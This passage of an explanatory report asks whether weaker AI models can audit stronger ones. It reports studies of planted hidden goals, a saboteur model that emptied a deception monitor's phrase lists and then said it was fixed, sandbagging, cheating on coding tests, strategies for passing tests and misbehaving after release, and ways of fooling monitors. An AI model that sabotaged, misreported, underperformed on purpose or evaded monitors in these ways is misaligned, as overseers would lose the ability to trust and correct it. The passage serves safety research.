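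This reply does not answer the objection as it applies to N+1 itself. N+1 is useful only if people read its output, and a theorem about logs does not cover what that output might persuade them to do. Someone also has to decide which theorems are worth proving, by listing the ways a system like N+1 could do harm. Making that list takes a security mindset and a general account of what a schemer would want, but not the ability to predict its moves. People can add to the list and argue about it before anyone switches N+1 on.

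## Searching for failures and hidden goals

When nobody can state the theorem they need, the staff have to look for problems in N+1 directly. They can run a program that searches for inputs on which N+1 fails, or they can guess what its goals are and check the guess. The search requires a way to recognise failure but no theory of N+1's mind, whereas guessing its goals requires at least a rough theory.

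### Searching by score

Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails, can be largely mechanical. A program tries an input, scores how close the target came to failing, varies the input and keeps whatever raises the score. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, used this kind of search against KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. FAR.AI trained an attacking program with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the attacker won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and the same exploit worked on two other Go programs.

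The attacker learned from rewards for winning, and nobody had to explain how KataGo chooses its moves. A system can therefore find failures in a much stronger one if it can recognise a failure and try often enough. The attack is perhaps the clearest counterexample outside mathematics to the second premise of the argument against AI helpers.

Language models can search in a similar way. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), researchers tried to reproduce the model behavior from each of the four steps of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. They gave a short description of each behavior to an auditor built on the model GLM 5.2. The auditor invented scenarios for a second copy of GLM 5.2, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the behavior had appeared. Some steps took far more trials than others. If a scenario triggers a behavior 1% of the time, an auditor needs about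 300 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. More computing power can make up for some lack of insight, but only if the staff can describe the behavior well enough for a judge to recognize it.

Researchers searching for a hidden goal often can't specify in advance which behavior to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews methods for detecting several kinds of misconduct, including sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. Each method requires researchers to specify the behavior in advance, and usually to provide labelled examples of it.

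*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) measured how much auditors' success depends on knowing what to look for. Researchers trained models to secretly serve a particular party, then gave auditors increasing amounts of information about the loyalty. Five techniques that relied only on the models' answers never detected it, even when the auditors knew when it would show. Detection rose only when they knew whom the model served, and the increase was modest.

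*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that may need less guesswork. Retraining a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers can reveal hidden behaviors, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them and the training examples don't closely resemble them. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and researchers haven't yet compared it with other auditing methods.

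### How an alignment audit works

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has hidden goals or harmful tendencies. Nobody knows the right answer for a real model, so researchers test auditors with a game in which one team hides something in a model and another looks for it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models for this purpose. Their procedure went as follows:

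1. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattery, hostility to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies learned from conversations that displayed the behavior, others from documents that described it.
2. Many copies confessed when asked. The team collected the questions that drew confessions and trained the models to answer them without giving anything away. They used two methods, one of which also penalised the confessions directly.
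3. They checked that each model still showed its behavior and rarely confessed.
4. An AI investigator that did not know the behavior questioned the model until it had used up a fixed budget.
5. The investigator named ten candidate behaviors, and another model judged whether any of them was right.

Allowing ten guesses is generous, because if N reported ten suspicions about N+1, the staff would still have to find out which of them, if any, was true. Some versions of the game include ordinary models with nothing hidden in them, which shows how often the auditors raise a false alarm.

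Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind, with human players, for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers can train a chatbot on scores from a reward model, which scores answers roughly as human raters would but makes systematic mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained the target to exploit those mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Four teams investigated the target, and three found the hidden objective.

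People can therefore uncover a goal that a model is hiding, at least when the model is no smarter than they are. But four teams are too few to estimate how often people would succeed, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

### Auditing agents

AI auditors can play the same game hundreds of times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three of them:

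- An investigator played the game of Marks and colleagues and won 13% of the time. Its main weakness was that it fixed on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.
- An evaluation agent wrote tests for behaviors that researchers specified. In 88% of runs its test could tell a model with the behavior from one without it.
- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations at once, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

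In one successful run, the investigator saw signs inside the target model that it recommended bottled water too often, then questioned it to confirm this. The investigator could do this without being a good schemer, because it needed only a clue, a guess and a way to check the guess. Success depended on tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data.

*AuditBench* ranked tools differently. Its investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and the experimenters added one tool at a time. The table shows how often one of its ten guesses was right.

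| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| An auxiliary model writes varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| An auxiliary model has the target write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| An auxiliary model supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations between the target and Petri | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internals that is meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

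The three best tools make the target produce a lot of unusual text, which may contain a clue. One target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the target. But when a tool made the target write the user's messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different labs, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

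A clue helps only if the investigator can interpret it. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool that reads the model's internals pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in thinking of the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy.

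Expecting the wrong kind of adversary can also do harm. Petri's standard scenarios are largely about high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Investigators who read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the others did, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas borrowed from Petri, such as self-preservation. They more often spotted a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong (41 of 64 runs instead of 17). But they identified a model with a strong hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for investigators who only chatted. If the staff tell N to expect a power-seeking schemer, N may overlook a goal that doesn't fit the description.

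In January 2026, Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). In one transcript, a saboteur was asked to repair a crashing program that monitored other models for deception. It emptied the program's lists of suspicious phrases and reported that the problem was fixed. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to go through the results. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident in identifying each saboteur.

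Petri's report and average scores exposed only one of the three. Petri had almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but the summary obscured this evidence because the innocent models also behaved oddly at times. If ten of 2,100 conversations score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.04. The researcher succeeded because he read the worst conversations himself. A laboratory that relies on N can do the same by asking N for its most alarming evidence as well as its conclusion.

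### Planted goals and real ones

In all these games, people chose what to hide, such as flattery, sabotage and secret loyalties, so an auditor who knows what safety researchers worry about has a head start. A goal that arose by accident in training might be one that nobody has a word for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviors help as much with natural ones. *AuditBench* gives one reason for doubt, that training a model narrowly on one behavior changes a small, readable part of its internals. A goal that developed gradually may be spread more widely.

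The way researchers plant a behavior also affects the results. Investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on average with the easiest group of *AuditBench* models, which had learned the behavior from documents and received milder training against confession. With the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received stricter training, they succeeded 22.2% of the time and did worse with most tools than with chat alone. Nobody knows which group a real schemer would resemble. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted biases about race, gender and age. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often auditors found the bias by talking to the model, with a correlation of 0.79. Laboratories worry about models that have learned to hide their behavior, and these are much harder to catch.

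Sandbagging has been hard to catch even when people plant it. *AuditBench* cites a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which conversation alone was not enough to identify the models that were holding back. *Auditing games for sandbagging* adds that the game used only questions with clear right answers, and that sandbagging may be harder to spot in open-ended work such as research.

None of these games involved a target more capable than its investigators. Claude Haiku 4.5 is stronger than Llama 3.3 70B, and in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* the auditor and the target were the same model. Laboratories do use weaker models to examine stronger ones. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of two auditors of Claude Opus 4.5, but no goal had been planted, so nobody can say what the auditors missed. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well N would do against N+1.

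### What the target notices

A model that detects a test can spoil it, so whoever designs a test for N+1 has to work out what N+1 will detect. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were tests. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

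Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in September 2026 with 746 newer transcripts and twelve models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, which suggests that N+1 will be better at this than N. The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 between the two studies doesn't measure progress, because they used different transcripts.

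Li and colleagues also found that all the models they compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, mostly because of the models' different styles, an effect few human testers would have thought to control for.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and may not behave differently if it does. The evidence on behavior is mixed:

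- In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of a test greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models.
- *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced models' covert misconduct, while removing such reasoning increased it.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise.

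*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

A model's awareness of being tested is harder to measure when the model doesn't mention it. Researchers can look for this awareness inside the model, or train the model to give a visible sign of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that adds type hints (notes on the kinds of data a program handles) to its Python code only when it thinks it is being tested. If the hints appear and the model has not mentioned a test, it has recognised the test without saying so. This works for a model trained to give the sign, but N+1 would not give it.

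### Making a test convincing

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic distinguished clues to being tested that a scenario needs from those that come from careless writing. A scenario about abuse of authority has to give the model unusual authority, even if that looks suspicious, but it doesn't need a user who behaves implausibly or a computer that gives inconsistent replies. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios with specific names and places, moved temptations later in the conversation, and added a second model that sends unrealistic steps back to the auditor. Claude models then mentioned being tested less often, with a median drop of 47.3%. However, some models overlooked the subtler temptations, so their failure to misbehave doesn't show that they would resist a temptation they noticed.

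Using material from deployed systems also makes tests more realistic. The "realism win rate" is how often a model shown a test and a real conversation side by side picks the test as the real one, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when Anthropic gave auditors instructions, tools and code from deployed systems.

*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes a method that needs even less foresight. Before each step, the auditor shows its draft to the target, which criticises the draft's realism and chooses between versions. Realism win rates roughly tripled for three of the four models tested. The auditor doesn't have to identify what reveals the test, because the target's criticism does. In effect, the method turns part of the tester's problem back into a search guided by a score.

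However, the target has to give honest advice. To keep recognising tests, N+1 could approve a scene with an obvious flaw and look for that flaw later. In early experiments, other models could also do the judging, so N could take over, but it would miss any clue that only a more capable model notices. Even the best versions stayed below 50%.

This is the strongest support that the work on testing offers for the second premise, because it is hard to learn from a less capable system what N+1 can perceive.

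### The test as a game

Tests may never be perfectly realistic, so it is useful to know how much evaluators can learn from imperfect ones. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may be hostile. The AI need not be conscious for this to apply. For example, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them.

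In the simplest version, the laboratory tests N+1 once and releases it for one real use only if it behaves well in the test. The payoffs below are for a hostile N+1 that gains 1 by misbehaving in real use and nothing otherwise.

| N+1 in the test | N+1 in real use | Payoff to the laboratory | Payoff to N+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves | Behaves | 1 | 0 |
| Behaves | Misbehaves | −1 | 1 |
| Misbehaves | Never released | 0 | 0 |

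If N+1 can recognise the test, it behaves well until its release and then misbehaves. The staff learn nothing from the test, or from any number of others like it.

Now suppose N+1 can't tell the test from real use and doesn't remember one during the other. It has to misbehave with the same probability, *p*, in both. It passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and then misbehaves with probability *p*, so its average payoff is *p*(1 − *p*). Its best choice is *p* = 1/2, which gives it an average payoff of 1/4 instead of 1. The laboratory's average payoff rises from −1 to 0, even though N+1 is as hostile as before.

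With more tests the effect is stronger. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, 10,000 real tasks. A naive evaluator might assume that a hostile assistant plants a flaw in 1% of its programs. Such an assistant would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing. But a strategic assistant would choose *p* to maximise

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

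The assistant's best choice is *p* = 1/1,001, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, it plants about ten flaws. The tests would probably catch it, and would limit the damage if they didn't, but they would be much weaker evidence than the naive evaluator believes.

The result changes again if the assistant can recognize some real tasks as real. Suppose one real task in 500 contains something that could never appear in a test. The assistant's best strategy is then to plant flaws only in tasks with such a sign. It would pass every test, however many there were, and plant a flaw in about 20 of the 10,000 real tasks. Extra tests would be wasted money. The staff would do better to remove the sign, either by making the tests more varied or by restricting real tasks to kinds that the tests cover. A designer who thinks only about making tests look real might overlook the second option.

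These calculations use a general account of what the AI wants and what it can tell apart, so nobody has to simulate its reasoning. The account could still be wrong. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI cares only about what happens after release and that the evaluator recognises every flaw, and they warn against treating results about such a simple model as results about the world. For example, if N+1 can do harm that looks like good work, it has no reason to behave well, and more realistic tests will not expose it.

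### When the target exploits a weak helper

FAR.AI's success against KataGo is also discouraging. If an attacker with few resources can find weaknesses in a superhuman Go program, then N probably has weaknesses that N+1 could find. In 2023 FAR.AI wrote that, to its knowledge, no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve this problem before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that they never would.

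The risk is greatest when N's verdicts help to train N+1. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that even when a helper only audits, there is some pressure towards models that fool it, because the staff act on the results. Suppose that nine in ten training runs produce a bad model, and that N approves every good model and one in ten bad ones. If the staff retrain until N approves, they will select for models that fool N, even though no model has tried to, and 47% of the models they end up with will be bad.

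Later experiments support the distinction between training and auditing. *Position* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which developers trained models directly against a monitor that read the models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept exploiting the reward but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. In a milder example from *AuditBench*, the stricter training against confession taught models to withstand an automated interrogator and made them harder for other investigators to audit. However, *Position* also cites research by Guan and colleagues (2025) in which weaker monitors effectively oversaw stronger agents.

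A target can also try to get past a reviewer without being trained to. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* had to get past a reviewer to reach a higher score, and they sometimes disguised forbidden plans. Besides keeping N's verdicts out of N+1's training, the staff can hold back one auditor until the final check. If N+1 had a long-term goal and understood its situation, it might still try to fool that auditor, but it would have only partial knowledge of the tests and no chance to practise.

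## Whether skill at catching deception brings skill at deceiving

Training N to catch N+1's deceptions may also teach N to deceive, as the third premise of the argument against AI helpers implies. Researchers have looked for such a link in people and in language models, usually by having the same players both lie and judge. Only one direction of the link matters to the laboratory. The premise is that good detectors can deceive, so it could be true even if many good liars were bad at spotting lies. A good detector that deceives badly would be a counterexample.

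### People who lie and people who catch liars

*You can't kid a kidder* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012) tested whether people who are good at detecting lies are also good at telling them. In the study, 51 adults played a lying game in ten small groups of strangers. The players first filled in a survey of their opinions on ten topics, such as a ban on smoking in public places. They then took turns speaking for about 20 seconds, giving either their real opinion on a topic or the opposite one, as instructed, while the rest of the group judged whether they were lying. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

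Some judges are simply more suspicious than others, so the experimenters used a score that separates suspicion from skill. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, give the formula:

d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A judge who labels 60% of the lies and 40% of the truths as lies scores 0.51. A judge who labels 80% of the lies and 80% of the truths as lies scores zero, despite catching more of the lies. The experimenters scored speakers with the same formula, using other people's judgements of them, so good liars get low scores.

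Better detectors tended to be better liars. The correlation between the two scores was −0.35, which is negative because good liars have low lying scores. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) repeated the game with 75 people and found a stronger correlation, −0.47. If both skills follow a bell curve, these figures imply that 61% to 66% of above-average detectors are also above-average liars, compared with 50% if the skills were unrelated. The true link may be stronger, because luck affects scores based on at most 20 statements per player, but the two skills are still far from identical.

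Hardly anyone in these games was good at catching liars. The judges were right 54.1% of the time in 2012 and 51.5% in 2015, when they did no better than guessing. The correlation is therefore based mostly on small differences among poor detectors, and is weak evidence about how well a very good detector could deceive.

Nobody knows what the shared ability consists of. In the 2012 study, neither skill was related to intelligence or empathy, and Wright and colleagues tentatively suggest that everyday practice may improve both. In the 2015 study, people who considered lying more acceptable were better at lying but no better at detecting lies, so what helps with one skill evidently need not help with the other.

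Other studies have found a weaker link or none. Wright and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that found no relationship, though liars and judges did not interact in them. Turi (2025) ran a version of the game with 60 members of the public and 80 prisoners in Romania for a doctoral thesis, *Dark Personality and Interpersonal Deception in Prison*. The correlation was −0.28 for the public, with a margin of error extending almost to zero, and 0.04 for the prisoners. According to Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals*, the researchers had wondered whether prison would sharpen the shared ability by giving people many opportunities to practise deception. They concluded that the link depends heavily on context.

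These games also differ from N's job because the judges had no evidence to check when someone lied about, for example, their opinion of smoking. N can compare what N+1 says with its code and logs. Much of N's skill might consist of careful checking, which would not make it a more convincing liar.

### Games that score both skills in language models

Language models can play hundreds of games, so researchers can practically rate their skill at deception and detection separately. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) adapts the popular game of the same name. Five of the seven players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and the other two are impostors who pretend to do tasks while killing crewmates. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote to eliminate a suspect. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or removing both impostors.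 The impostors win by surviving until they equal the crewmates in number or time runs out. The models received the rules but no advice about lying.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave each model two Elo ratings, one for its results as an impostor and one for its results as a crewmate. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in rating into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

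The gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. In a game without draws, the expected score is the player's chance of winning.

| Points behind the opponent | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

After each game, the rating changes by 32 times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected score. An impostor rated 400 points below the average crewmate gains 29 points for a win and loses only 3 for a loss, because it was expected to lose.

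In 810 games among 11 models, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the others, but as crewmates they did only about as well as smaller models. In a later version of the study with 18 models, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. In a separate set of 400 games with only two models, Llama 3.3 70B was the better impostor and the much smaller Phi-4 was the better crewmate.

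These results weaken the third premise, because some models matched the best detectors but were far worse at deceiving than the best deceivers. They also give some reason to doubt that N can do its job. If each generation improves at deceiving but not at detecting, N will fall further behind each new target.

However, the crewmate rating is only a rough measure of detection. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, and five of them share each result, so one good detector may make little difference. Both would make the models look more alike at detection than they are.

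The impostor rating may also measure skills other than lying. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed more than a million tokens of discussion from 1,100 games of Among Us. The models mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies, and did so more under social pressure, but this rarely improved their chances of winning. An impostor's success may depend more on when and where it kills than on what it says in meetings.

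It is also easy to find the opposite case, a model that deceives well but judges poorly. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025), four models tried to deceive other models in two games. In one game, a model was told that it was misaligned and had to persuade an evaluator to approve it. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet deceived Llama 3.3 70B every time it was their evaluator. Yet the same Llama model had been the better impostor in the two-model Among Us games.

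Pham did not score detection separately, and the evaluator had only a conversation to judge from. Model N would have much the same disadvantage if a laboratory let it question model N+1 but not read N+1's logs.

### How strong an overseer has to be

Even if catching deception does not require skill at deceiving, it may require general ability close to the target's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how close. They had models play four games in which an overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop a deceiver, called Houdini. As in Among Us, they gave each model a separate rating for each role. They then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

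The games work as follows:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly killing them.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the deceiver alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong answer to one chosen input. The overseer has to notice that something is wrong.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to prevent it. A third model narrates the results of their plans over five simulated months.

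Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the ratings and used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a deceiver 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | What greater general ability improved | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles, but overseeing more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseeing only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both roles, but deceiving more | 10.0% |
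| Wargames | Overseeing, with little change in deceiving | 9.4% |

All four estimates are poor. The one for Debate looks better only because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. But 400 points is a wide gap, and people would prefer the weaker model's answer in about one vote in eleven. The gap between N and N+1 may well be smaller.

Two of the estimates are close to the 9% that the Elo formula gives for a gap of 400 points, but this is a coincidence. The formula applies to the gap between two players' ratings in a particular game, which may be much larger or smaller than the gap in their general ability. An overseer needs a rating in the game about 380 points above the deceiver's to have a 90% chance of winning. N would fall short of that even if it were as capable as N+1, unless the task favoured the overseer. The laboratory can choose tasks that do, for instance by giving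 N access to records that N+1 cannot alter.

The estimates also assume that the laboratory can work in stages, with each newly checked model becoming the overseer of a stronger one. An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose that an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a deceiver of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating. The target is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. If every stage has to succeed, the results are:

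| Number of stages | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four stages are best here. With more, the danger that some stage will fail outweighs the benefit of smaller steps, which is close to Wentworth's worry about a chain of a hundred policemen. Engels and colleagues find that one stage is best if the deceiver has the advantage at equal ability.

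A single game may understate N's chances, because an auditor can succeed by catching one deception out of many. If N has a 10% chance of spotting each hidden flaw and N+1 plants ten, N has a 65% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that spotting one flaw is independent of spotting another. If N has a blind spot and N+1 plants all ten flaws there, N may find none.

In Debate and Wargames, general ability improved overseeing but not deceiving. These ratings seem to count against the third premise, but both have less interesting explanations. In Debate, the two debaters compete for the judge's vote, so one can only do well at the other's expense. In Wargames, the models all used similar strategies, and the narrator decided what worked. Backdoor Code is more informative. The stronger models' apparent improvement in deception there was mostly an improvement in programming. They wrote more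 backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

In Mafia, unlike in Among Us, overseers gained more from general ability than deceivers did. The difference may be partly because each Mafia game used one model for all five villagers, so a better model improved the whole team. In the larger Among Us experiment, a good crewmate might be teamed with several bad ones.

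The experiments have other limits. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well current systems deceive. More importantly for the third premise, the experimenters compared finished models that differ in many ways. If strong models are good at both tasks, general ability could be the reason, and training N to detect deception might not change its ability to deceive.

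### Finding software flaws and exploiting them

Computer security has a similar problem, because a person who can find a flaw in a program can often use it to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software with a tool that would also have helped attackers.

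A precise description of a software flaw gives an attacker much of what they need to exploit it. By contrast, if N reports that N+1 lied about a particular test result, the report does not make N or anyone else a better liar. It becomes more useful to a deceiver if N also explains which clue exposed the lie. The security case is therefore a better guide to N's work on software than to its work on transcripts.

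### Detectors that cannot deceive

Some of the best deception detectors cannot deceive. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that represent its internal activity. A linear probe, for example, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using examples of honest and dishonest text.

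*AI Deception* divides the capability for deception into perceiving the situation, planning, and carrying out the plan. A probe can do none of these, since it is only a weighted sum. An auditor such as N needs to perceive the situation and perhaps do some planning, which may be why skill at catching deception overlaps with skill at deceiving in systems that can do both.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple examples and tested them on more realistic behavior by Llama 3.3 70B. In one test the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC for telling deceptive answers from honest ones ranged from 96% to 99.9% across the tests. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary, unrelated answers, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

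Even with those figures, N would have a lot of work left. If N+1 gave a million ordinary answers and 100 deceptive ones, the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider this performance too weak for a robust defence.

Researchers can build probes that catch deception without knowing its details. Anthropic built them for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave dangerously in response to a particular trigger. It trained the probes on generic examples, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The examples contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behavior, yet the probes' AUROC scores exceeded 99%. Because researchers had planted the behavior deliberately,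 the result may not carry over to a goal that developed by accident.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested probes on Among Us. Probes trained on a model that had been told to pretend to be dishonest scored over 95%, even when given only the deceptive statement without the model's written reasoning. A possible weakness of such tests is that impostors and crewmates receive different instructions, so a probe might detect the impostor's role instead of the lie and flag an impostor's true statements too.

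*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a set of 6,464 statements from Among Us games that can separate lying from playing the impostor, because it includes impostors who tell the truth and crewmates who lie, as well as the usual combinations. Crewmates rarely lie unprompted, so the experimenters had models replay the crewmate's situation with an instruction to state a particular falsehood. In tests that also covered other kinds of misconduct, *Telling FIBS* found probes effective at detecting sabotage and deception that a model does not mention in its reasoning.

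The Among Us experimenters excluded statements that a judge found misleading but not false, the kind of equivocation that Milkowski found most common. Other tests rarely include such statements either. Only three of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues examined touched on misleading people with technically true claims, and none made it a main subject. A probe that detects outright lies well could therefore miss much of what a careful deceiver would say.

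Another reason probes might stop working on N+1 is that they depend on the target's internal activity differing in a consistent way when it deceives, and a more capable model might not preserve that difference. *AI Deception* lists among the field's main challenges the possibility that models will learn to manipulate interpretability tools. As with N's verdicts, the danger is greatest if the laboratory uses the probe's alarms to train the target.

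Probes are nevertheless counterexamples to the third premise as a general claim about detectors. With a probe, the laboratory also would not need N to work out each lie from the transcript alone. N could choose training examples, run the probe and compare its alarms with the logs. It would still need judgement to decide which of the 10,000 alarms deserve a person's attention. It could abuse that role by discarding the real ones, but doing so would take very little skill at deception.

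## Whether an AI that can reason like an adversary acts like one

Even if every good auditor were also a capable deceiver, the laboratory could still use N as long as N did not deceive it. The fourth premise of the argument against AI helpers is that relying on such a system is dangerous anyway. The stronger version is that a system able to deceive will also be inclined to. People are a counterexample. Novelists plan murders, actors play tyrants, and security testers break into the networks of companies that hire them, yet very few of these people take up crime.

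Security testers are the best comparison for N because they attack real systems, but unlike burglars, they have permission. The client agrees in writing beforehand which systems they may attack, and a tester who attacks any others may face prosecution. Contracts and the law therefore help keep people with an attacker's skills from taking on an attacker's aims.

### The actor and the part

Yudkowsky's point that an actor need not share a character's aims also applies to friendly characters. Developers train models to play a helpful assistant, and he thinks a model could do this without wanting to help. In the 2023 interview, Patel objected that a child whose parents tell him to be nice is more likely to become nice than to fake it for 20 years. Yudkowsky answered that his parents had tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, and that he had learned to give the required answers whether or not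 he believed them. When Patel pointed out that most people keep the religion they grew up in, Yudkowsky replied that religions survive only if they keep enough followers, and that a religion from aliens would lose far more of them. He thinks the assistant role is about as foreign to an AI as an alien religion would be to people.

This is a reason not to trust N merely because it is polite, or to fear it merely because it has played a schemer in a red-teaming exercise. If a model were wholly separate from the roles it plays, practising a hostile role would not change its behavior elsewhere. Researchers have tested this by training models to misbehave in one narrow area and watching what they do in others.

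### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. They called the effect emergent misalignment because training on narrow misconduct had produced misconduct in areas the training did not cover.

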